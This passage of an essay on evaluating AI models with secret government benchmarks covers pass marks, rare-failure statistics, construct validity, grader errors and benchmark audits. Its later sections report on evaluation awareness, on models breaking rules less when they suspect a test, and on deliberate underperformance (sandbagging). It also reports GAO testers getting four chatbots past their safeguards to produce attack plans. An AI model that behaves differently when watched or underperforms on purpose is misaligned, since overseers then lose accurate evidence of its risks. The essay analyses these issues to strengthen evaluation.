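The ministry also needs a rule for scoring repeated answers to the same item. Suppose the model gets an item right 70% of the time and the ministry asks five times. If the ministry averages the answers, the model earns 0.7 points on average. The model gets the full point 84% of the time if a majority must be right, 17% if all five must be right, and 99.8% if one is enough. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) makes the same observation about a set of graduate-level science questions, and suggests choosing the rule by how much error the user can tolerate. A hospital that will act on one answer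 has reason to use the strict rule. On a hazard test, the lenient rule is often closer to the threat, since an attacker can ask several times and needs only one right answer. A secret pass mark of 90% could therefore mean very different things under different rules.

### Choosing the mark

Professional exams often get their pass marks from expert judgement. In the Angoff method, each judge on a panel estimates the chance that a candidate who is only just good enough would answer each item correctly. If three judges say 95%, 90% and 85%, the item contributes their average, 0.9, to the pass mark, and the sum over all 200 items might come to 180.

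Researchers have used such marks for language models. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) compared models with the standard for a "minimally qualified" human candidate, and *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) used the pass mark of a professional body for privacy experts. That mark is a scaled score of 300 out of 500, which corresponds to somewhere between 66% and 83% of questions correct, so a model that answered 75% correctly might have passed or failed.

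A deeper problem with borrowing a human mark is that judges can picture a borderline engineer because they have worked with some, but a model may correctly answer questions that engineers find hard and miss ones they find easy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that the question writers assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty for humans too. Either way, a panel's guesses about a borderline model need checking against real models' answers. For a hazard test, the borderline candidate would be the weakest model that gives criminals serious help, and the panel could try the items on models whose effects it already knows. The NSA has not made public how it chose its own threshold.

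Alternatively, the ministry can start from the costs of the two errors. These are the error rates for the 200-item fitness test at different pass marks:

| Pass mark | 88% model passes (false pass) | 92% model fails (false fail) |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | 38% | 5% |
| 180 | 23% | 12% |
| 182 | 11% | 25% |
| 184 | 5% | 43% |
| 186 | 1.5% | 64% |

Suppose the ministry is offered only these two kinds of model, in equal numbers. If both errors are equally bad, 180 is the best mark in the table. If a false pass is ten times as bad as a false fail, perhaps because the missed flaws let in attackers, the best mark is 186, and the ministry rejects almost two thirds of the good models. If most of the models on offer are bad, the mark should be higher still. On a hazard test, clearing the 92% model is the worse mistake, so the ministry would lower the mark.

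I find it hard to see how anyone could settle these costs precisely, 

an official might object, and the objection is fair. But any pass mark implies some view of the costs. A ministry that picks 180 because 90% is a round number is treating the two errors as about equally bad, whether it means to or not.

Recomputing results with different pass marks can show how much depends on the choice of mark. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of office-type computer work, passes a piece of work if it scores at least 85% overall and isn't poor on any single criterion. The paper recomputed the results of 1,463 runs with pass marks from 75% to 95%. The ranking of the systems became noticeably less stable only at 95%, where 7% of runs passed. This is reassuring if the aim is to compare systems, but a government decision about one model doesn't depend on its rank. If the pass mark changes, a model near it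 can keep its place in the ranking and still go from a pass to a fail.

### Failures too rare to see

Some requirements allow almost no errors. For example, the ministry may want an assistant that never sends a secret file to an outsider, and may try to confirm this with a run of trials without a failure.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. So 300 clean trials support only the claim "below 1%", and 200 support "below 1.5%". If one trial failed, the ministry would need about 470 trials in total to claim "below 1%". These bounds hold only if the trials are independent. If the 300 are really 60 situations, each reworded five times, the bound could be as high as 5%.

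Whether "below 1%" is good enough depends on how often people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests would probably complete a 300-trial test with no failures, but it would fail 100 times a day on average in a service with a million daily requests.

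Trying each prompt only once or twice can also understate how often a model fails. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. Failures still occurred about 5.5% of the time with the temperature set to zero.

Clean results still have some value. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far they should shift an evaluator's odds between a higher failure rate and one half as large. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean trials shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, so the evaluator learns very little. Kaur works at the research lab of a security company, but the arithmetic is easy to check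 and is correct.

An evaluator may be able to avoid sampling when the task is narrow. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a sample can miss problems the model gets wrong, and proposes measuring the largest problem size up to which the model makes no errors. This suits multiplication, but nobody can list every program that might contain a flaw or every way of asking for a secret file.

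### Butler and Finelli's argument

This problem arose in aviation decades before language models. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could show that software was reliable enough to trust with lives.

Critical aircraft systems are required to have a failure probability of about one in 10 million to one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even a rate of one in a billion per hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A regulator can accept a lower standard, which is sensible for many uses of language models, but it should present that choice as a decision about acceptable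 risk and not as a test result.

Butler and Finelli next assume that software failures behave like random events. A program does the same thing every time it gets the same input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, defend the use of probability against engineers who reject it altogether for design faults. They argue that people are uncertain about whether the faults exist and how often they will matter, and that probability is the natural way to express this uncertainty. The assumption seems easier to accept for language models, which pick words at random. It is harder to accept that the failure rate stays constant, because it won't if attackers learn which requests work.

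The argument assumes that testers must run the system for about as long as its average time between failures. For a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, that is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average, and the three failures needed for reasonable error rates would take 342 years.

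Testers also have prior evidence, because they know who built the system and how. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much this helps. An observer with no prior opinion who sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will last another t hours. To be confident of a million hours after testing for only a thousand, an observer must already have believed the system would last roughly that long. The test adds almost nothing to that belief, and a good record with earlier products rarely justifies it.

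A better reply is that tests can run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. Language models are closer to this case than flight controls are, because the relevant rate is failures per request, and evaluators can send requests to many copies at once. By the 3/n rule, three million trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. Running that many trials is possible for short questions, but hardly for hacking tasks that take hours. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, and denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. But they noted that other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the program that marks the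 answers can be trusted. If that program misses most of the failures, three million clean results are very weak evidence of a low failure rate.

Butler and Finelli then rule out two shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program still failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, but on less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up before rare ones, so each successive fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

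The other shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority, it should fail on about three inputs in a trillion. The estimate holds only if the programs fail independently, and testers can confirm that only by looking for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures the shortcut was meant to avoid measuring. When Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Inputs that are hard for one team's program tend to be hard for another's. The same caution applies to a language model behind a filter. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, the pair might miss one in a million if their misses are independent, or one in 1,000 if the same wording gets past both.

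The argument does not rule out gaining confidence in ways other than counting failures. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing a system so that mathematical proof and reliability analysis become manageable, for example by keeping the number of interacting parts low. This helps little with a language model, which has billions of learned weights and no precise specification to prove anything against, but it may help with the simpler software around the model. The ministry can't show by testing that its assistant will never try to send out a secret file, but it can run the assistant on a machine with no outside connection and confirm the isolation by checking the cables.

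## Whether the score predicts how the model behaves in use

A score can have almost no chance error and still be poor evidence that a model will do its job. Suppose the ministry wants a language model to summarise intelligence reports for analysts who don't have time to read them all. It takes 200 old reports, has the model summarise each one, and marks every summary as acceptable or not. The model gets 180 acceptable marks, or 90%. To conclude that it is fit for the job, the ministry has to accept four things:

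1. The marks are correct, so about 90% of the summaries really are acceptable.
2. The 200 reports represent the task, so the model would do about as well on other reports.
3. The task represents the job, so a model that writes acceptable summaries actually helps the analysts.
4. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.

These are links in a chain, so strong evidence for three of them can't make up for a break in the other.

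The idea comes from educational testing. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity belongs to the conclusions and decisions people base on a score, rather than to the test itself, so the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure in which the tester writes out each inference between the marked answers and the final decision, then looks for evidence on the doubtful ones. Kane's inferences go from the marked answers to how the person would do on other questions of the same kind, and then to how they would perform outside the test. These are close to the first three links above. The fourth link matters less when testing people, because an examiner can usually assume that a learner driver, for example, wants to pass.

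Published benchmarks often come with little evidence on any of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The reviewers used keywords and then a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. That figure is approximate because coding the papers took judgement, and when two experts read the same paper, which happened for 46 papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review covered academic benchmarks, and classified ones may be better or worse.

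### Whether the marks are correct

Two good summaries of the same report may not share a single sentence, so the ministry uses a second language model as the grader. Suppose only 80% of the summaries are really acceptable. The grader accepts 97% of the good ones, but it also accepts 60% of the bad ones because they read well. The score is then

0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.896

and the ministry sees 90%. Adding more reports won't help, because the grader will make the same mistakes on them.

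*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing an automated grader's marks with people's marks on a representative sample. The network is a group of government AI institutes that includes those of the US and the UK. In this example, the check would take little work, since someone who re-marked 50 of the accepted summaries would find about seven bad ones. It might also reveal faulty items, such as a report whose marking guide lists the wrong main point.

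A harder problem is that automated grading can change what the ministry measures. The guide warns that it pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily mark. A machine can check that a summary has the right names and dates, but it is harder to check whether the summary kept the difference between "the source saw the convoy" and "the source heard about the convoy", which may matter more to an analyst than the dates. Bean and colleagues' figures suggest that academic benchmarks also lean towards easy marking. About 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and 41% used nothing else. Only 13% used human ratings.

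### Whether the reports represent the task

The ministry probably picked its 200 reports because they were readily available. Suppose 160 of them are short and come from a single source, and 40 are long and contain conflicting accounts. The model summarises 152 of the short ones acceptably (95%) and 28 of the long ones (70%), for an overall score of 180 out of 200 (90%). If half the reports an analyst receives are long ones, the same model's rate in use will be 82.5%.

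A confidence interval doesn't cover this error, because it is calculated as if the test reports were a random draw from the reports analysts receive. If the ministry knows the real mix, it can correct the score by giving the long reports more weight. But its figure for long reports comes from only 40 reports and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the corrected score is rough.

Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, while 12.3% took all of their items from whatever data was readily available. They give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. A test built from old intelligence reports could have a similar bias. Reports with an agreed summary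 on file are the easiest to mark answers against, but they may also be the ones that analysts found clear.

The wording of requests also varies in use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes AI agents that cope well with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but fail or act differently when someone rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning. The ministry's test used one carefully written instruction 200 times, so it did not measure how the model will respond when forty analysts each word the instruction differently.

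### Whether the task represents the job

Messick described two ways in which a test can fail to measure what it is meant to. It can leave out part of the ability, or the score can depend on something that isn't part of it. The summarising test leaves out a good deal because it presents each report alone, while an analyst might need to know that a new report contradicts one from last week or bears on a question the minister asked this morning. The score would also depend on formatting if the marking guide demanded exactly five bullet points, since a model that wrote an excellent summary in four would lose the mark. About a fifth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review required a specific output format, and the review recommends testing the ability to follow a format separately so that it doesn't distort the score.

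Statistics can help a little. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two criteria that go back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, which treats a score as

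score = loading × ability + error

A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on the ability being tested. If scores and ability are standardized and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests of the same ability is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

The ministry could run a few dozen models on its own test, a public summarising test and a mathematics test. If its test correlates at 0.72 with the public summarising test and 0.3 with the mathematics test, it probably measures something about summarising. If both correlations are 0.72, it may just measure how good a model is in general. But agreement with a public test can't show that the score predicts how well a model does the job, because the public test presumably leaves out last week's report as well.

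Testing a model on the real work gives the most direct evidence of how it will behave in use. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Real tasks, however, cost more and are much harder to mark.

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy doesn't settle whether a model is fit for a particular use. An analyst who gets 60 summaries a day from a model with 90% accuracy will see about six bad ones. That may be tolerable if the analyst opens the original whenever something looks odd, but it probably isn't if the model decides which reports nobody reads. The Princeton University researchers similarly say that an agent that scores 90% may suit work where a person stays involved but not work it does alone. They also object that accuracy counts harmless and disastrous errors equally. For example, a clumsy sentence and a missing "not" would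 each count as one error.

They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and separated accuracy from four other properties:

- consistency, or doing the same thing when the task is repeated;
- robustness to changes in wording and surroundings;
- predictability, or whether the model's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, meaning how bad the failures are.

Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while an overall measure of the first three barely improved. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they come from a small set of benchmarks. Newer models may also be steadier. But a ministry can't take a higher score as a sign that the model has also become more dependable.

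### What NIST and CSIS recommend

The researchers were commenting on NIST AI 800-2, the draft guidance on automated benchmarks that CAISI released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft describes them as best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less effective for evaluations that are subjective, changing or dependent on a person working with the model. The draft also tells evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or only a proxy for it.

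By these criteria, an automated benchmark is a good way to test whether a model can find a flaw on line 212 of a program, but a bad way to test how well it summarises intelligence. Whether a summary is good is partly a matter of opinion, the topics change with events, and an analyst is always involved. The ministry can still use the 200-report test to reject very poor models, but it needs other evidence to choose among the rest.

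*The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the Pentagon gather that evidence by judging models as it would judge junior staff officers, on how well they interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity. It argues that commercial benchmarks use clean data and clear questions, while military decisions involve missing information and an enemy who is trying to deceive. CSIS searched a large public archive of research papers and found that benchmarking studies tied to language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, with only about 2% related to defence. Most of the defence-related studies concerned cyberattacks and biosecurity.

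The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A search of public papers can't find classified benchmarks, and a shortage of defence benchmarks doesn't prove that general ones predict badly. CSIS is also arguing for its own project, a "Defense Benchmarking Suite". CSIS's most useful proposal, an uplift study, doesn't depend on the 2% figure. The study would give the same task to people with and without the model and measure the difference. For the summariser, half the analysts would work from summaries and half from the full reports, and the ministry would compare how long they took and how many important facts they missed. This would test the third link directly. It might show that a model that scores 90% makes analysts' work worse because they stop opening the originals, or that one that scores 80% helps because they wouldn't otherwise get to most of the reports.

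NIST has also started to look beyond benchmark scores. Its ARIA programme combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. An August 2026 NIST draft on testing, discussed by Corporate Compliance Insights, refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, lists how well tests before deployment predict a system's functionality, risks and impacts afterwards as one of the field's open questions.

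### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Even if the items stay secret, a model might work out that the ministry is testing it, because the 200 old reports arrive one after another with identical instructions and nobody ever asks a follow-up question. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and treats a model's tendency to consider the question, and to act on the answer, as separate and harder to measure.

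The best-known measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use is a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which *EvalDetectBench* extends with newer tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which ones were tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. Those models are now old, and the ones a government would test today may well do better.

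Another approach looks inside the model. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical rule, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones using only a model's internal activity. It worked in all six models they tried, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each. This seems to me weaker evidence than the transcript results would suggest on their own,

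 because the probe may pick up differences in style between the two sets of prompts, and the model may make no use of the information.

Changes in behaviour are better evidence that recognising a test matters. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments on covert rule-breaking in which models broke the rules less when they wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Removing such reasoning could make them break the rules more. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

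A model that recognises tests can have a much lower failure rate in them than in use. Suppose an assistant wrongly puts secret text into an outgoing message in 5% of risky situations, and the ministry runs 300 trials of such situations. If the model recognises 80% of the trials as tests and makes no mistakes in those, the ministry should expect three failures, compared with 15 if the model recognised none. It would then estimate the failure rate at 1%, a fifth of the true rate, even if every trial were secret and perfectly marked.

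The ministry can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, and the International Network recommends reporting any that turn up. But the network cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring that is still a research problem.

For the summarising test, this link is probably less worrying than the second and third. A model may take a little more care if the input looks like a test, but it can't write better summaries than its ability allows. The risk is greater when a test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, or when a low score is the favourable one.

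### Deliberate underperformance and weak elicitation

On a hazard test, anything that lowers the score can cause a false pass, including a model underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Researchers have trained models to do badly on chosen subjects while keeping their other skills. Some models have also underperformed without such training, in artificial set-ups where they read that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. These experiments show that sandbagging can happen, but not how often it happens in real government tests. The evaluation-awareness figures don't show this either, because a model that can recognise a test won't necessarily fail it on purpose.

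Convergent validity offers a partial check. If a model is among the best on every public test of programming and security but does poorly on the classified one, the evaluators should find out why before they clear it. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the classified test measuring something else.

A more ordinary cause of low scores is weak elicitation, meaning the evaluators haven't done enough with instructions, tools and computing time to bring out what the model can do. Suppose Model B scores 62 on the 100 flawed programs from the original hazard test, where the ministry clears any model that scores below 70. Someone then reads the 38 failures and finds that the model refused to answer 15 times and gave eight answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. It gave readable answers on the other 77 programs and got 62 of them right, or 81%. If it would do equally well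 on the remaining 23, its score with better instructions would be about 81, and the ministry has cleared a model that is well above the threshold.

A high score on a hazard test therefore proves that the model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat. A low score is weaker evidence. It proves only that these evaluators, with their tools and deadline, didn't get the model to do the task, and an attacker may have more time.

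The International Network advises evaluators to try different instructions and settings during elicitation, record what they changed, and read transcripts of failed attempts. They should do this on different items from those they use for the final score. Otherwise they may pick instructions that happen to suit the test items, and the score will be too high. As a starting point, the network suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of all items and keeping 20–30% for the final run.

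Following that advice would leave only 40 to 60 items for the score in a small classified benchmark of 200. For a model with a true rate of 70%, the standard error would rise from 3.2 percentage points to between 5.9 and 7.2. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning items matters more than their share. A ministry could therefore tune on unclassified items and save all the secret ones for the final run, as long as the two sets are similar.

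Too much elicitation is also a mistake on a fitness test. If a specialist spends three weeks perfecting the instructions but the analysts then write their own, the score will overstate what the analysts get. The test should use the instructions and tools the analysts will have.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested four chatbots by using them as a customer would, without telling the companies. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, came out on November 18.

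The GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used US products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO randomly assigned two of them to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Investigators then tried to get past the safeguards and obtain a plan. All four products resisted at some point, for example by refusing or removing information, but all gave usable information within 12 hours of testing. The GAO checked the results through research and expert consultations and judged the plans largely viable, though they contained errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event.

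This design avoids much of the problem with the fourth link. The investigators tested the deployed systems, with their filters and account monitoring, and the companies had no chance to prepare. The models could still have suspected a test, but nothing about the accounts indicated one. The conditions were close to real use but not identical. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, moderates accounts differently according to risk, and considers the paid US accounts the GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones. It might therefore have moderated a free account more strictly.

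Four successes in four tests are too few to show that the safeguards always fail. If the tests were independent attempts with the same chance of success, p, the chance of four successes would be p⁴, which is above 5% for any p greater than about 0.47. So even on these generous assumptions, the results are compatible with safeguards that stop half of all such attempts. Each product was tested only once, and a single success is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the attempts weren't a random sample. The GAO chose two scenarios out of the many that a criminal might try, and its investigators probably had more patience than most people and different skills.

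FedScoop reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and said that a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. But these prompts weren't separate trials, because an investigator who gets a refusal tries something else and needs to succeed only once. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests don't support comparisons between the products.

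The tests are much better evidence that a determined person could get past each product's safeguards in less than a day, because one success per product is enough to establish that. Hazard tests are similar in that a success proves more than a failure does.

It is less clear how much the chatbots added. Anthropic objected that the GAO had no baseline, such as a group using only ordinary web searches, and so couldn't measure uplift. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate these from ChatGPT's contributions. Both objections seem right, but neither changes the fact that the safeguards failed.

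OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. IBTimes UK reports that the new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. This is encouraging, but it doesn't repeat the GAO's test, because the investigators had adapted their requests to the older model's answers and would have adapted them again to the new model's refusals. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and the GAO report contains no independent check of it.

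The ministry could use the covert design to test its summariser. NIST (2026) says monitoring after deployment is needed to confirm that an AI system works reliably in real-world conditions. The ministry controls the network where the summariser runs, so it can add five old reports a day, with known good summaries, to the analysts' ordinary queue. After 40 working days it would have 200 results, with analysts' real instructions and little to mark the old reports as a test. The ministry would have to remove telltale dates and make sure nobody acted on stale intelligence. It couldn't do the same with a classified hazard test on a public chatbot, because every item would pass through the developer's servers.

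## What secrecy protects and what it prevents others from checking

Many of the checks described so far, such as re-marking a sample of answers, require access to the test items. With a classified benchmark, only people the ministry has authorized have that access. Whether the secrecy is worth this restriction depends on what it protects.

### The case for secrecy

A developer that has the items can train a model on them, and may even do so by accident, because training data includes much of the public internet. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents this for a public set of 500 real software bugs, where a model's repair must pass hidden tests. OpenAI probed three models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem for some items. This is a good reason to keep items away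 from developers, but a private benchmark does that without making disclosure a crime.

Classification is easier to justify when an item is dangerous. If one of the ministry's programs is a copy of real hospital software with an unrepaired flaw, the item and its answer are instructions for an attack. But a program that the ministry wrote for the test and nobody uses teaches an attacker little more than a textbook exercise would. Hickok, a critic of Executive Order 14409, accepts that classifying the benchmark also stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

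A developer that knows enough about a test's rules may also game it without seeing any items. De Mooy discusses thresholds based on training compute, such as an earlier federal one of 10²⁶ calculations. A developer can stop just short of that number and then improve the model with further training that takes little compute. Similarly, if the developer of model A learned that every item in a hazard test was about web servers, it could train the model to be bad at attacking web servers. The ministry therefore has some reason to hide the topics too.

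### Whether to hide the threshold as well

Suppose the ministry hides the items of its original hazard test but announces that a model must score below 70 out of 100. Model A would score 74, but its developer doesn't know that, so it can't tell that the score needs to drop by five points. The developer can use the threshold only if it can estimate the model's score, for example with a similar test of its own. It could then hold the score at about 65 and keep most of the model's hazardous skill.

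Hiding the threshold makes this harder, but the protection gradually weakens if the ministry tells developers the outcomes. For example, a developer might learn that versions scoring 60 and 66 on its own test were cleared and that one scoring 73 was not, which would tell it roughly where the threshold is.

A secret threshold also prevents outsiders from checking that the ministry treats companies alike. If model A scores 74 and a competitor's model scores 72, an official who prefers the competitor could set the threshold at 73 after seeing both scores. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but developers can't rule it out. Once the items are hidden, keeping the threshold secret seems to add fairly little security in exchange for losing this check.

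De Mooy wants the government to state in unclassified form which kinds of ability lead to a designation, what evidence it requires and how the NSA Director decides, but she does not ask for the number. A developer could then predict before training ends whether its model would face review.

### Errors in benchmarks

The case against secrecy is that it prevents outsiders from finding errors in a benchmark. Audits have found errors in well-known benchmarks, and outsiders find many of the errors in benchmarks they can inspect.

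FrontierMath is a mostly private set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, developed with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after the full review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

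Epoch reviewed the whole benchmark, so the 42% figure has no sampling error, but some corrections may have fixed unclear wording rather than wrong answers. The figure also can't be applied to other benchmarks, because this one includes problems that take a specialist days to solve, and those are unusually hard to check. Still, if the two reviews counted the same kind of error, Epoch's first estimate was too low by a factor of about eight.

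OpenAI had also checked SWE-bench Verified carefully when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 items, and OpenAI kept 500. Its later audit covered 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, about 82 items. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct repairs because it required details the problem description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name.

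The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 benchmark items, or 16%, are faulty. The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 items OpenAI audited, which o3 had not solved consistently. Faults were likely among these because a model will keep failing an item that is impossible to pass. The other 362 can't be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, but their tests might be too lenient.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, describes an automated filter that examined all 731 public items and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged items (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Unlike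 the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public set, though the filter may have missed broken items among the 445 it did not flag.

Models can pass broken items. The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the items, or about 587, but only 531 were sound even by the lower count of broken ones. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken items. Some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete repairs.

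The evidence that *outsiders* find the errors is weaker. Epoch and OpenAI corrected their own work on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and a ministry could do the same with cleared staff. But both had missed many errors in their first reviews. A developer whose model unfairly fails a public item also has reason to complain, and the ministry will get no such complaints about a secret one. AI models did much of the searching for errors in the FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro audits, so the ministry would also want a strong model on its cleared machines to do this.

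None of the audits measures the error rate of the NSA's test. It may be lower than the rates they found, because some hacking items are easy to verify. If the people who wrote an item have broken into the practice machine themselves, the item can at least be solved.

### What wrong answers do to a pass mark

Suppose 10 of the ministry's 200 flawed programs, or 5%, have the wrong line number in the answer key. A model that finds the real flaw gets no point for those, so even a perfect model scores 190. If a model finds the real flaw with probability q, its average score is

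0.95 × q

and it needs a true rate of 0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 94.7% to average 90%. The ministry thinks it has set the pass mark at 90%, but in effect it has set it at almost 95%.

When the answer key was correct, the model with a true rate of 92% failed the fitness test 12% of the time. With errors in the key, it must get 180 of the 190 sound items right and fails 90% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 95% fails 35% of the time. If the ministry had raised the pass mark to 188 to guard against luck, even a model with a true rate of 98% would pass only about 27% of the time.

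These errors are more dangerous on a hazard test with the same items and mark, because the 92% model would score below the mark 90% of the time and could then be launched.

The effect of errors in the answer key depends on how the ministry set the pass mark. If it used the score of a model of known ability on the same 200 programs, the errors lowered the pass mark too, and much of their effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the ministry picked a round number or relied on a panel that assumed the key was right.

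Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that FrontierMath scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Such errors are tolerable for someone who only wants to rank models, but they matter much more to a government that compares a single model with a fixed threshold.

### The dispute over Executive Order 14409

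Critics of the order mostly accept that the test items should be secret, but object to the secrecy around everything else. De Mooy concedes that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but complains that the government has published no criteria and described no route of appeal. She wants written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and release by default when the review period runs out.

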